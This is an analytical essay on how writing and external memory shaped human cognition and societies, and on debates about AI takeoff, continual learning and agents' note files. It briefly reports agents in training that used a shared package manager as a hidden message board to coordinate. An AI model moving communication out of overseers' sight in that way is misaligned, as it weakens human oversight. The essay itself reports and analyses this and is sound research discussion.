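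The Vai men were not randomly assigned to learn the script, so abler men might have been more likely to learn it. If that explained the results, the readers should also have done better on the sorting and reasoning tasks, but they did not. The comparison is therefore fairly good evidence that practice with the script produced the specific skills, and that learning to read does little by itself for general reasoning.

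The Vai study is much weaker evidence against Goody and Watt, whose argument concerned whole societies comparing texts over centuries. The Vai had few texts to compare, and Scribner and Cole expected wider effects where people put writing to more varied uses. The tests also measured what people could do without their records, whereas the historical argument is about what people can do with them. A ledger might let a trader run a larger business than his neighbour even if he reasons no better.

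### What a number system does for its user

A notation can help even when long-term storage hardly matters, as with a problem that fits on a scrap of paper. *A Representational Analysis of Numeration Systems* (Zhang and Norman, 1995) analyses this for written numbers, treating a calculation as drawing on information from both the person's memory and the marks on the page.

*A Cognitive Taxonomy of Numeration Systems*, an earlier and shorter paper by Zhang and Norman (1993), compares multiplying 73 by 27 with multiplying LXXIII by XXVII. It divides each small multiplication in the problem into five steps. A step is external if one can read the information it needs off the page, and internal if one has to remember it. Zhang and Norman worked through the steps for Greek letter numerals and for Hindu-Arabic numerals, the ordinary digits 0 to 9. The table also applies the rule to Roman numerals,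 using the step of the problem that multiplies 70 by 20.

| Step | Hindu-Arabic: the 7 in 73 times the 2 in 27 | Roman: LXX times XX |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the powers of ten | On the page: each digit is in the tens place | In the head: X means ten and L means fifty |
| 2. Add the powers | On the page: count the places | In the head: tens times tens make hundreds |
| 3. Find the basic values | In the head: the shape 7 means seven | Partly on the page: two Xs are two tens, but one must know that L is worth five Xs |
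| 4. Multiply the basic values | In the head: 7 × 2 = 14 | In the head: 7 × 2 = 14 |
| 5. Put the power back | On the page: write 14 so that it ends in the hundreds place | In the head: a thousand is M and a hundred is C, so write MCCCC |

With Hindu-Arabic numerals, steps 1, 2 and 5 are external. In the Greek system all five are internal, because a single letter stands for a value such as 300, and its shape doesn't show the 3 separately from the hundreds.

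To multiply 73 by 27 in Hindu-Arabic numerals, a person first multiplies 73 by 7 to get 511. They then multiply 73 by 2 to get 146, and write it one place further left because the 2 stands for twenty. The sum is 1,971. This takes four products from a memorised table, and the columns show which digits to add.

In Roman numerals, one can multiply LXXIII by each sign of XXVII in turn. Multiplying by X changes every L to D, every X to C and every I to X, which gives DCCXXX, and there are two Xs. Multiplying by V gives CCCLXV, and the two Is give LXXIII twice. All the signs then go into one pile:

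DCCXXX + DCCXXX + CCCLXV + LXXIII + LXXIII

To add Roman numerals, one pools the signs, then exchanges five Is for a V, two Vs for an X and so on, until the pile becomes a number such as MDCCCCLXXI. Roman numerals make addition simpler in one way, because nobody needs to know that 7 and 5 make 12. Multiplication is harder because one has to remember how each pair of signs combines.

Notations also differ in how many symbols they use for the same number. The number 447 takes 447 stones in a tally, 15 signs in Egyptian numerals, 11 in the Roman form that Zhang and Norman use (CCCCXXXXVII) and three digits in Arabic numerals. A number ten times as large takes ten times as many stones, but only one more digit.

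This analysis describes where the information is, not how much faster or more accurate people become. In an experiment in Zhang and Wang's *The Integration of internal and External Information in Numerical Tasks*, having a number in view seemed to change how people worked with it. In earlier studies, volunteers compared two-digit numbers with a standard they held in memory, and they seemed to treat each number as a single quantity. Zhang and Wang showed both numbers on a screen to 32 students, who processed the digits separately. When the standard was 65, the students took longer over 36 to 39 than over 41 to 44, although the first group is further from 65, apparently because the large final digits interfered. The comparison is between separate experiments that also differed in other ways.

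Roman merchants calculated on counting boards rather than doing long multiplication on wax tablets. Zhang and Norman classify these boards as a number system. A board shows both the number of counters and their positions, so it spares the user much of the same work that written digits do. Unlike a board, written digits leave the calculation on the page for someone else to check.

Even so, Europe took about three centuries to switch, although an individual could benefit from the new notation as soon as he had learned the method. According to *Learning and understanding numeral systems*, Hindu-Arabic numerals replaced Roman ones between about 1200 and 1500, for reasons that are still largely unclear.

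### Counting without number words

Number words are also a kind of notation, but one that people carry in their heads. The Pirahã, a hunter-gatherer people in the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008), in *Number as a cognitive technology*, tested this by showing people spools of thread and asking how many there were. When the experimenters added spools one at a time, everyone used the word *hói* for a single spool. When they started with ten and took spools away, some people used *hói* for as many as six, so the word seems to mean something like "few".

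The main experiment tested whether people without number words can match quantities exactly. Fourteen adults, most of the adult population of one village, saw a set of spools and had to put out the same number of balloons. The tasks differed in how much people had to keep track of. In the simplest task, the spools stayed in a line on the table and participants placed the balloons alongside. In the last task, which only nine people did, an experimenter dropped the spools one by one into a cup the participant could not see into.

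| Arrangement of the spools | Correct trials |
|---|---|
| Evenly spaced line | 54 of 56 (96%) |
| Line broken into uneven groups | 50 of 56 (89%) |
| Line pointing away from the participant | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Line hidden behind a folder | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Dropped into a cup | 12 of 36 (33%) |

In the three harder tasks, errors grew with the number of spools, as they do when people estimate. Answers for four or more spools typically varied by 15 to 21% of the true number, so someone matching eight spools would often be off by one or two. Frank and colleagues concluded that the Pirahã understand that one balloon too many makes a match wrong, but lack a way to keep track of an exact quantity across a gap in time or space.

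Peter Gordon, who had tested the Pirahã earlier, found that they made errors even when the objects stayed in view. Frank and colleagues suspect this was because he used AA batteries on an uneven surface, where they may have rolled around. *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition*, which compares three studies of the Pirahã, disputes that number words matter so little for the simple task. It argues that language plays a fundamental role in recognising any exact quantity above three.

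The 2008 study had no comparison group that lived in the same way but spoke a language with number words. The Pirahã also have little practice at such tasks, which might explain some of their errors. *Verbal interference suppresses exact numerical representation* (Frank, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2011) addressed this by giving English speakers similar matching tasks while a second task occupied their verbal memory. Unable to use their number words, they estimated, as the Pirahã had. Because the experimenters controlled the interference, this is the most direct evidence of cause in any of the human studies here. It shows that people can lose exact memory for quantity within minutes when they lose access to number words, and recover it afterwards.

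The gain is large but applies to a particular kind of task, and it depends more on the code than on the amount of storage. A Pirahã speaker with unlimited paper could draw one stroke per spool and do well on these tests, but would still have no quick way to multiply 73 by 27.

### Records and the size of societies

The Seshat databank lets researchers study writing across whole societies. Its contributors have coded hundreds of past states, chiefdoms and other independent political units by century for features such as population, territory, levels of government, money and writing. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* (Shin, Price and colleagues, 2020) uses data on 285 of these societies from 30 regions, from the beginnings of farming almost to the industrial era.

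An earlier team had combined 51 variables into nine broad measures and summarised these with principal component analysis, a method that replaces many related measures with a few scores. The first score rises with all nine measures and accounts for 77% of the variation, so it works as a rough index of complexity. Shin and colleagues also looked at the second score, which accounts for only 6%. The more advanced a society's writing, texts and money are for its size, the higher this score is.

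As complexity increases, the average of the second score falls, then rises, then falls again. It would stay flat if size and records always grew together. Societies first grow mainly in size. At a complexity score of about −2.5, which Shin and colleagues call the Scale Threshold, improvements in records and exchange start to outpace growth in size. At about −0.5, the Information Threshold, growth in size becomes faster again. Upper Egypt was near the first threshold around 3600 BC, and Susiana, in what is now Iran, was near the second around 3000 BC. The researchers suggest that societies reach a size at which poor records limit their growth, and that better records then allow them to grow further.

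That would be a threshold effect, but the thresholds are bends in an average plotted against complexity, so they are little guide to how many years the changes took. Some societies did change quickly. The Kansai region of Japan rose from −0.57 in AD 400 to 0.20 in 500 and 1.64 in 600, by which time it was adopting Chinese script, Chinese-style fiscal policies and a legal code. Those innovations already existed on the mainland, so Kansai benefited in much the same way as readers of an abandoned library would.

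Shin and colleagues also found that the complexity scores fall into two clusters with few societies in between. They concluded that this was probably an artefact of the database, whose records for different regions begin at different dates and levels of development, rather than a sign that societies passed rapidly from a simple state to a complex one. *The two types of society* applied another clustering method to Seshat and again found two main groups. That confirms the pattern in the data, but a gap between clusters doesn't by itself show that societies crossed it quickly.

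There are other reasons to be cautious about the thresholds. Shin and colleagues drew their main conclusions by inspecting graphs, and they describe the boundaries as elastic and porous. Writing and texts are also among the nine measures that make up the complexity index, so the index is not independent of writing. Some variables may reach the top of their scale, which would make the most complex societies look more alike than they were.

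The analysis includes only six American regions and omits the Maya, the Aztecs and Teotihuacan. Most of the six never reached the Scale Threshold, and only Cuzco, under the Inca, crossed both thresholds. Its complexity score was 0.02 in AD 1500, and its second score was very low, at −2.26. The Inca ran an empire without writing in the usual sense and kept records on knotted cords called quipus. Either quipus served enough of the same purposes as writing, or a society can become very large without much improvement in its records.

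Causation could also run the other way, since large states need scribes and can afford to train them. Shin and colleagues propose that the scarcity of animals able to carry people or heavy loads kept many American societies small, so that they had less need for writing. Such animals might explain both larger states and better records elsewhere. A database with one reading per century can show that two things tended to rise in a certain order, but it is too coarse to rule out these explanations.

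David Wolpert, one of the Seshat researchers, has since worked with the historian Kyle Harper on a more explicit theory. *The computational power of a human society* (2025) models both a society and its natural environment as computers, with a written archive as part of the computer. Such a model could make claims about information thresholds more precise, but someone would still have to measure how much computing power a given set of records adds.

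The archaeologist Fairservis quotes the scholar Ignace Gelb's remark that "a civilization cannot exist without writing". That close association makes the effect of writing hard to isolate, since writing usually arrived together with cities, taxes, schools and growing populations. The Vai are a rare exception. They had had a script for about 150 years when Scribner and Cole arrived, and a fifth or more of the men could read and write. Although this is a single case, and 150 years is short compared with the history of Mesopotamia, the Vai were almost indistinguishable from their neighbours in economic life, social organisation and material culture, apart from being mostly Muslim.

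## Arguments and forecasts that carry the human case over to AI

Nobody can rerun human history without writing, so people who want to know whether AI will make a similar leap have mostly argued about why humans pulled away from other animals so quickly and whether the same cause could operate in AI. Much of this debate took place in blog posts and their comments. It concerns culture in general, of which writing is a late part, but it also applies to external memory, because a lasting record would let agents pass on what each of them learns, as people do.

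### What evolution was selecting for

Humans became far more capable than any other animal within a few million years of splitting from chimpanzees, which is quick by the standards of evolution. Some writers infer that AI will also take off suddenly at some point. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, rejected that inference in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

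1. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for designing tools, doing science or accumulating culture. It favours whatever helps an individual leave descendants now, and an individual gains little by passing knowledge on.
2. When a trait is not under selection, large improvements can lie within easy reach for a long time. A few simple changes to a chimpanzee could therefore have made it much better at culture.
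3. AI developers select for usefulness all along, so they will pick up such improvements as they become available.
4. The usefulness of AI should therefore grow fairly continuously, even though human powers did not.

In Christiano's view, AI can improve continuously and still improve fast. He expected someone to build a slightly worse version of a transformative AI before anyone built the transformative AI itself, and he thought the worse version would already change the world very quickly.

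Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, questioned the argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He offered three explanations for why other animals lack advanced culture, and roughly estimated how likely each was to be the most important. Culture may not be worth much to an animal until its general and social skills are nearly human (40%). It may be useful but not directly selected for, as Christiano supposed (45%). Or it may be too complex for them to acquire (15%).

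The first explanation is the biggest problem for Christiano's argument. Ngo supported it with Lewis and Laland's work on transmission fidelity, in which the value of culture rises steeply once copying becomes accurate enough. If this is why chimpanzees have so little culture, a breeder who had selected them for usefulness from the start would still have seen little progress and then a great deal, because steady selection would not remove the steep rise.

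Ngo also doubted that AI developers would find every simple improvement promptly. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early form of them in the book *Perceptrons*. If new ideas and computing power multiply each other's effects, an idea found ten years late could cause a bigger jump, because far more computing power would be available by then.

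Ngo gave a 50% chance that simple changes would have made animals much better at culture, and a 30% chance that humans will continually pursue all the simple but powerful changes to AI. One reader said that Christiano's argument seems to need both, which on those figures has a probability of 15%, and asked why Ngo had not moved much further towards expecting a sudden takeoff. Ngo answered that this was a reply to a reply to a supporting argument, so he had little confidence that they were still discussing the right thing. Another reader thought that what matters is the developers' target rather than their skill, so even clumsy developers would produce steady gains in usefulness if they kept measuring it.

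For external memory, Christiano's third premise looks fairly strong. Developers know that agents forget, and they have already released many partial remedies, including memory files, searchable archives, compaction and skill files. Ngo himself noted that people can fill the gaps in what an AI can do. Users who paste the same background documents into every session already do by hand some of what a good memory system would do for them. These points make a jump from nothing to everything unlikely, but the value of memory could still rise steeply. Notes might be barely worth reading until models become good enough at writing and judging them, and then quickly become very valuable.

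### Learning that dies with the learner

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, explained the human leap differently in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is Nate Soares's phrase for a sudden, broad gain in AI capability that outpaces the system's safety training.

Pope compared learning within a lifetime with evolution. Almost everything an animal learns disappears when it dies, and only its genes carry anything forward. If a brain makes two small adjustments per second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. If culture then saves even one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns, more than 100,000 adjustments survive where one did before. The figures are guesses, and they count an adjustment in a brain as equal to a step of evolution, but the ratio is so large that considerable errors would not change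 the conclusion. On this account, humans leapt ahead because culture began to preserve what individuals learned, which did not require a sudden improvement in their brains.

AI developers, Pope continued, don't waste learning on that scale. They put most of their computing power into one large training run, on text that already contains much of human culture, instead of running billions of short-lived learners and deleting each one. They do train each new model from scratch, but the newest run is so much larger than earlier ones that reusing what those learned would add little. If every run used four times as much computing power as the one before, for example, all the earlier runs together would have used only about a third as much as the latest. Pope concluded that AI has no untapped source of improvement comparable to the one culture opened up for humans, so the human leap is no evidence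 that AI will make one. He thought AI progress could still become very fast for other reasons, such as AI systems speeding up AI research or gathering their own training data, but he expected those changes to be less abrupt.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied in October 2023 that animals do pass on what they learn. Parents teach, the young imitate, and beavers leave dams to their offspring. In some regions of the monkey cortex, about 10% of the neurons fire both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it, which looks like a mechanism for copying behaviour. If monkeys could already learn from each other this way, and more copying would have brought huge benefits, it is strange that they never came to copy more.

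Kulveit suspected that something else had changed, perhaps that ideas had begun to spread from brain to brain faster than they died out. This would have started a second process of variation and selection on top of the genetic one. He illustrated this with a fantasy world in which anyone who repeats a particular string of 128 bits gains a large advantage. The creatures there may have been able to transmit 128 bits for a million years, but nothing happens until one of them stumbles on the right string. If human culture began in a similar way, the human case would make a discontinuity in AI more plausible.

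Pope answered that the animal channels are roughly saturated. They already carry about as much as they can, so knowledge can't build up from one generation to the next. This explains the beavers, who inherit a dam but not a growing body of knowledge about dams. However, the question is then whether what animals pass on can keep growing, rather than whether they pass anything on, and Pope's arithmetic doesn't explain why only humans pass on knowledge that keeps growing. Kulveit's more modest conclusion therefore still holds. Without knowing what made human culture open-ended, nobody can be sure that training on human text already gives AI the same thing.

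### What agents learn after training

*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025) sums up Pope's view of AI by comparing training to a single, continuous lifetime, with no billions of discarded lifetimes to draw on. This describes training fairly but leaves out what happens afterwards. An agent that spends an afternoon in an unfamiliar code base may find out which tests are unreliable, which files people avoid changing and why an earlier fix failed. Unless something saves those findings, the next agent starts from the same weights and has to discover them again. Kulveit made a similar point about GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, noting that a user could explain something new to it and find the information missing in another chat. In this respect, agents in use are closer to Pope's animals than to his humans.

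So AI agents do discard learning that could be saved, but probably much less, relative to what AI already has, than human culture began to preserve. A newborn animal has only its instincts, whereas a model begins every session with a large share of what people have written down. One session adds little to that, and much of it is repeated across sessions, since a thousand agents that run into the same bug all learn the same lesson. Developers also train new models every few months and can include records of earlier sessions, whereas animals could not pass on their experience through their genes.

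What remains is mostly knowledge of particular workplaces, and any real discoveries that agents make. Saving workplace knowledge would give a level jump within each workplace, limited by how much there is to know there. Discoveries could produce a rate change, but only if earlier ones made later ones easier.

In the comments on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, a reader asked whether newer models had undermined Pope's argument in another way, by recreating the arrangement he had called implausible, in which a lot of learning happens inside each attempt and a slower process runs outside it. These models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and developers train them on the results. Another reader disagreed, because training can adjust the weights in response to the content of the reasoning, which evolution could never do with an animal's thoughts, and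 because the model keeps its weights from one attempt to the next. This is a good answer for the training period, but it doesn't cover what a model works out in use.

Steven Byrnes, who works on brain-like AI, made the most useful criticism of Pope here in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). He divided cultural progress into generating and transmitting ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on those. Pope had discussed only the first part. To illustrate the other two, Byrnes imagined mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They receive no new data, yet they come out knowing more mathematics because they can tell which ideas are coherent and build on them.

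In January 2025 Byrnes judged that publicly available models could not do all three to any significant degree, mainly because their selections did not accumulate. A person can permanently drop a belief they realise is wrong, and the next edition of a textbook leaves out the error. A model's correction lasted only until the end of its context window. A memory file that the agent can edit removes that obstacle, because the agent can delete a wrong entry so that its successors never read it.

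The benefit of written memory also depends on how well the agent selects what to keep. Byrnes distinguished between testing an idea against the world and judging whether it makes sense. A programming agent can run its code and see whether the tests pass, so it can easily keep bad entries out of its notes. An agent that advises on business strategy may wait years to learn whether its advice worked, and must rely on judgement in the meantime. If this is right, written memory should help first in fields like software. Elsewhere, an agent could fill its notes with plausible mistakes, much like the simulated societies of Winters and Charbonneau that failed after adopting too many bad changes.

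### Institutions and note files

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, focus on groups, whereas the writers so far treat culture as knowledge that passes between individuals. They argue that no earlier "intelligence explosion" consisted of better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language let knowledge build up over generations without anyone having to reconstruct all of it. Writing, law and bureaucracy then moved social intelligence into institutions that outlast their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what they did for the wider economy, and in the writers' view the accounting system was functionally more intelligent than he was.

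From this they conclude that more powerful AI will come from richer societies of agents and people, with roles, rules and organised disagreement, rather than from one enormous mind. They also cite earlier work by two of them on reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. When developers rewarded models only for correct answers, the models began to produce internal debates between different points of view. The researchers amplified these debates and found that they accounted for part of the models' accuracy.

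The example of the scribe supports measuring the capability of the whole system, but writing developed too slowly for it to support a sudden jump. Evans and colleagues use "explosion" for changes that took anywhere from centuries to millions of years, and they don't estimate how fast the next one will be. They also describe language models as trained on the accumulated output of human social life, which fits Pope's premise that AI already has the benefit of human culture. If so, AI has already had part of the gain from writing, and the remaining gain is whatever agents can add by keeping records and institutions of their own. The experiments with internal debate show that disagreement can help a model reason, but they don't test the effect of lasting records.

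Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues in *Write Things Down* (September 2026) that writing made learning scale. He compares biological evolution to the slowest and most permanent form of learning, and speech to a context window, which works well but loses things. He argues that something similar to the invention of writing happened to AI in early 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent Claude Code. Its harness had the model write many notes in plain text files that it could reread later to stay on course or resume a job. Thompson calls this a very crude form of memory and a way to simulate continuous learning. He credits writing things down with much of the past year's progress.

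He also discusses an episode at OpenAI that Patel had described as the rise and fall of secret AI civilisations. During training, agents had access to a shared package manager, a server that stores software components. By May, some of them were using it as a message board to ask one another how to make progress on tasks they could not solve. Patel found this strange, while Thompson thought it obvious, because a language model can only work by writing things down. Nobody had designed the package manager as a memory, but agents that could reach it used it to share information.

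Thompson's broader claim is harder to assess because note-taking harnesses spread at the same time as developers released much stronger models. Either change could have contributed to the improvement users saw in agents during 2025 and 2026. Better models also write better notes and use them better. His account is a plausible history of what agents do differently, but one can't tell from it how much weaker they would have been without their files.

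### What the first solver would gain

In June 2025 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel said he expected transformative AI later than many of his guests did, mainly because models lack continual learning. He had spent over a hundred hours building small tools with language models, for tasks such as tidying transcripts, and rated the results at five out of ten. He kept hiring people because a human editor who started at that level would improve over the months, and the models did not.

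He thought written notes were a poor substitute, and explained why with an analogy to saxophone lessons. A student tries to play, makes a mistake and has to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student, who has never held a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. No student will play well on the first attempt, however good the notes become.

Patel expected "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models" once developers solved the problem. Copies of one model could work in many jobs and pool what they learned, so a single model would in effect be learning every job in the economy. It might become a superintelligence quite rapidly, without further algorithmic advances. But in the same essay he said he did not expect the solution to arrive all at once, because AI companies have reason to release innovations quickly and the public would see a broken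 early version first.

By the end of the year he expected a much smaller lead for the first company to make progress on continual learning. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* compares continual learning to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. GPT-3 showed in 2020 how powerful in-context learning could be, and developers have been improving it ever since. He predicted that continual learning would also improve gradually, with a first version in 2026 and perhaps another five to ten years before it reached human level. He also expected rivals to copy the first company's method soon, because they could work it out by using the product.

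He also expected diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal from their work, the next thousand would learn less, and the millionth might see almost nothing new. Patel suggested that the gains might follow a power law in the number of copies at work. If the total learned grew with the square root of that number (an exponent chosen only for illustration), a thousandfold increase from a thousand copies to a million would multiply the total learned by about 32.

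In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, Patel partly returned to his earlier view, predicting that the returns to being ahead would accelerate. The best model would attract the most demanding work, learn from it and become better still. Customers would also find it harder to leave, since switching would mean giving up a model with months of experience in their organisation for one with none.

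The last two forecasts are partly compatible, because a rival can copy a method for learning on the job more easily than it can copy what another company's model has learned in a customer's office. The forecasts still disagree about how much that advantage is worth. In December Patel had pointed out that earlier supposed flywheels, such as user engagement with chatbots, had done little to reduce competition.

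All three essays are mainly about economic value and competitive position, which can jump without a jump in ability. Patel paid a human editor because a tool that never learned his preferences could not replace one. If such a tool slowly got better at learning them, he would keep paying the editor for a long time, and then one month he might not need to. The tool's value to him would jump from very little to most of a salary. That would be a threshold effect, and it fits with his expectation that early versions will be broken. Pooling lessons between copies could instead change the rate of progress itself, and his argument about diminishing returns matters most there.

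### Notes or new weights

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought Patel was worrying about the wrong thing. Transformer's January 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn* quotes him as calling continual learning a distraction that AI researchers find irresistible. If developers keep scaling their existing systems, he wrote, they will get "something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Patel with the weaker claim that models stuck at roughly their 2025 level, without continual learning, would still transform the economy.

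One of Patel's own examples supports Lambert. When Patel wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs were bad. He rewrote those paragraphs and showed the model his versions, and its later suggestions were good. The model lost that understanding when the session ended, but it had acquired it by reading text, without any change to its weights. If a harness had saved the rejected drafts alongside Patel's versions and loaded them at the start of the next session, the model would have had much the same information to work from.

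The saxophone is a harder case because playing it depends on trained muscles and a trained ear, which nobody can acquire by reading. Much office work consists of facts, preferences and procedures that people can write down, and an agent can save a working program where a student could only save advice. Still, some office skills may be like playing the saxophone. Patel doubted that a summary could capture the taste that a good editor develops over months. He had also seen Claude Code undo an optimisation that they had worked out together, because the reason for it had been lost in compaction.

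The case for gradual improvement through better notes starts from failures of that kind. Writing for a successor is difficult because the model has to distinguish what it learned on the job from what any fresh copy would already have, then record the former concisely. Developers can train this skill directly by having a model finish a task and write notes, giving the notes to a fresh copy, and rewarding the model for how well the copy does on related tasks.

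The context window need not fill up quickly either. If an agent has a million-token window and needs half of it for its current task, it can add 5,000 tokens a day to the notes it always loads and not have to start cutting them for 100 days. By then, a newer model may be able to condense the notes. Longer documents can stay on disk until the agent needs them. Each step is an ordinary improvement, and nothing here suggests that agents will suddenly begin to learn in a particular month.

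Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, suggested in a comment on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that with enough varied training, agents might learn to work out new situations as they go, taking notes for themselves. A large group of agents could also notice a skill that it lacked, build training exercises and update the shared model. The group might need a thousand times as much data as a person does, but it could still learn faster because tens of thousands of copies would be collecting data. This would not work for skills like winning a war, which nobody can practise a thousand times in parallel.

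Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher commenting on Patel's June essay, agreed that learning on the job was very useful but saw the gap between humans and AI as a matter of degree. People learn by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting. AI systems can do the same, he argued, but they are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, though both weaknesses were shrinking. He also thought that something else was holding AI back on most useful tasks. In software, for instance, models in mid-2025 usually failed because they were bad agents or got confused, which better memory would not have fixed.

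*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* makes the strongest case for a sudden change. It argues that current models have two kinds of superhuman memory. Their weights hold more facts and skills than anyone could acquire in several lifetimes, and a context window of 128,000 tokens holds a 300-page book with every word accessible. The two are not connected, so what a model works out in its context never reaches its weights. The essay compares scaffolds to the diaries and whiteboards that help people with amnesia get by without forming new memories. Since both kinds of memory already exist, progress could be quick if researchers connected them and no other big obstacle appeared.

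The essay concedes that scaffolds might be enough for practical purposes, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. But it argues that a model reading its notes probably recombines concepts it already has, whereas changes to the weights might let it form new ones.

The evidence that such a connection is close comes mainly from two designs by Google researchers. Titans adds a small memory network to a model, and this network adjusts its own weights during use when the input is surprising. In Hope, many parts of the model update themselves at different rates, so that new information can settle gradually into the slower parts.

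In one experiment with the second approach, models had to learn to translate Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. An ordinary model that learned from text in its context lost much of the first language when it learned the second, while a model with three levels of updating memory kept almost all of it. The experiment addresses catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to overwrite old knowledge when they learn something new, which has troubled researchers for more than 35 years.

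The models in these experiments were small. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights and the largest Hope model had 1.3 billion, compared with an estimated trillion in Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The translation result concerns retention, and the magazine Transformer noted that Google had not tested whether Hope could acquire new skills in real-world settings. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on the subject, told the magazine that the work was not a breakthrough and probably just made the model forget a little less.

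Cost could also slow things down. AI companies save money by running thousands of requests through the same weights at once. Patel estimates in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that a model like DeepSeek V3 runs most efficiently with more than 2,400 requests at a time, and that someone using a personal set of weights alone might pay a hundred times as much for the same computation. Large organisations could share one updated model among many employees, so they would probably benefit first. An overhang needs one missing piece that releases everything else, but here that piece seems to consist of several problems, including forgetting, choosing what to learn, and cost. Partial solutions to each are already useful.

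### The forecasts at the end of 2026

Several of the people in this debate gave dates or at least a direction.

| When | Who | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Patel | Even odds that by 2032 an AI learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does |
| Mid-2025 | Kokotajlo | Even odds of the same by the end of 2028 |
| August 2025 | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | No date, but some evidence that the problem is easier than it seems |
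| December 2025 | Patel | A first version in 2026, and human level perhaps five to ten years later |
| By January 2026 | Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic | A satisfying solution during 2026 |

Patel and Kokotajlo disagreed mostly about what would happen in between. Kokotajlo expected AI to take over much of the work of AI research first, which could compress five to fifteen years of progress into one to three. Even so, he expected the change to come in stages. Developers would update their models every month, then every week, then every day, before they found a more elegant method. Patel thought it very implausible that systems unable to learn as a child does would discover how to build successors that could.

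Two of these forecasts have a deadline of the end of 2026. Douglas's looks wrong, at least in Patel's sense of continual learning. In August 2026 Patel still described continual learning as a future development, and in September Thompson wrote that current language models do not learn continuously and that harness notes don't count. Someone who accepts a model with good notes as a satisfying solution could judge the forecast more favorably, since Douglas did not specify a test for it. Patel's more modest forecast, made in December, was that in 2026 AI companies would release something that they would call continual learning and that would count as progress towards it. His August essay mentions no such release. Amodei's remark is too vague to score.

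Thompson's own example involved a model from Anthropic, where Amodei and Douglas work. He was planning a home server with help from Fable 5, whose training data ended in January 2026. Computer memory was already expensive then, but it had become far more expensive by August. The model repeatedly made wrong assumptions about prices and advised him to wait because they would surely fall soon.

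## What notes and tools can add to a model with fixed weights, in theory

Much of the disagreement over notes and weights is about what a model can do with fixed weights and somewhere to write. Theoretical computer science has an exact answer to one version of that question.

### A fixed window and a store that can grow

A context window holds a limited number of tokens from a limited vocabulary, so it can hold only finitely many different texts. If a model always gives the same reply to the same text, an enormous table listing a reply for each text could in principle replace it. Computer scientists call a machine with a fixed number of possible states a finite automaton. No finite automaton can check, for texts of every length, whether each opening bracket has a closing one, because with enough nested brackets it runs out of states to keep count.

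Given an unlimited store that it can read and write, the same machine can in principle carry out any computation that any computer can. Alan Turing described a machine of this kind in the 1930s. It has a small table of rules and an endless tape divided into squares. At each step it reads one square, then follows the table to write a symbol there, move one square left or right, and enter a new state. Some Turing machines, called universal, can imitate any other whose description is on the tape.

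Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed that an existing language model could take the place of the rule table. The memory in this system is a list of named entries, and an entry called "op" holds the next prompt. The system then repeats a short cycle:

1. The software fetches the prompt from "op" and fills in any stored values that the prompt refers to.
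2. The model reads the prompt and replies with new values for some of the entries.
3. The software finds these values by simple pattern matching and updates the memory.
4. If "op" now contains the word "halt", the system stops. Otherwise it starts again.

Schuurmans limited the software to operations that a finite automaton could do, so that the extra power could not come from there.

The prompts make the system imitate a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols, 0 and 1. Each state has its own prompt. Suppose the machine is in state A at square 42, which holds a 0. The rule for reading 0 in state A is to leave the 0 in place, move right and enter state B. The software inserts the 0 into A's prompt, and the model outputs instructions to keep 0 in square 42, increase the position by one, and store the prompt for state B in "op". The next cycle starts at square 43 in state B.

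The universal machine's 15 states and two symbols make 30 combinations, but one state does the same thing for both symbols, which leaves 29 cases. Schuurmans ran all 29 prompts through Google's Flan-U-PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, with randomness switched off, and every reply was correct. Since the model never receives any other prompt in this system, those 29 replies prove that it will imitate the universal machine for as long as the run lasts, without any change to its weights.

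The pattern-matching software arguably still does part of the computation. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) removes it by using the model's own output as the store. The model reads two symbols at the front of a long text, adds its reply at the end and moves forward one place, so it eventually comes back to everything it wrote. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a universal system this way. In theory, then, the stored text can be in a file or in the model's own output, as long as the model can return to more text than its window holds.

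These proofs have limited implications for agents. In the 2023 system, the prompts contain the whole program, and the model only has to pick the right reply from a few options, which ordinary code could do faster and far more cheaply. The proof doesn't show that a model could come up with the right program for a new problem, which is what people want from an agent. Some models failed even at picking the right reply, and Schuurmans could not get reliable results from instructions that contained an "else".

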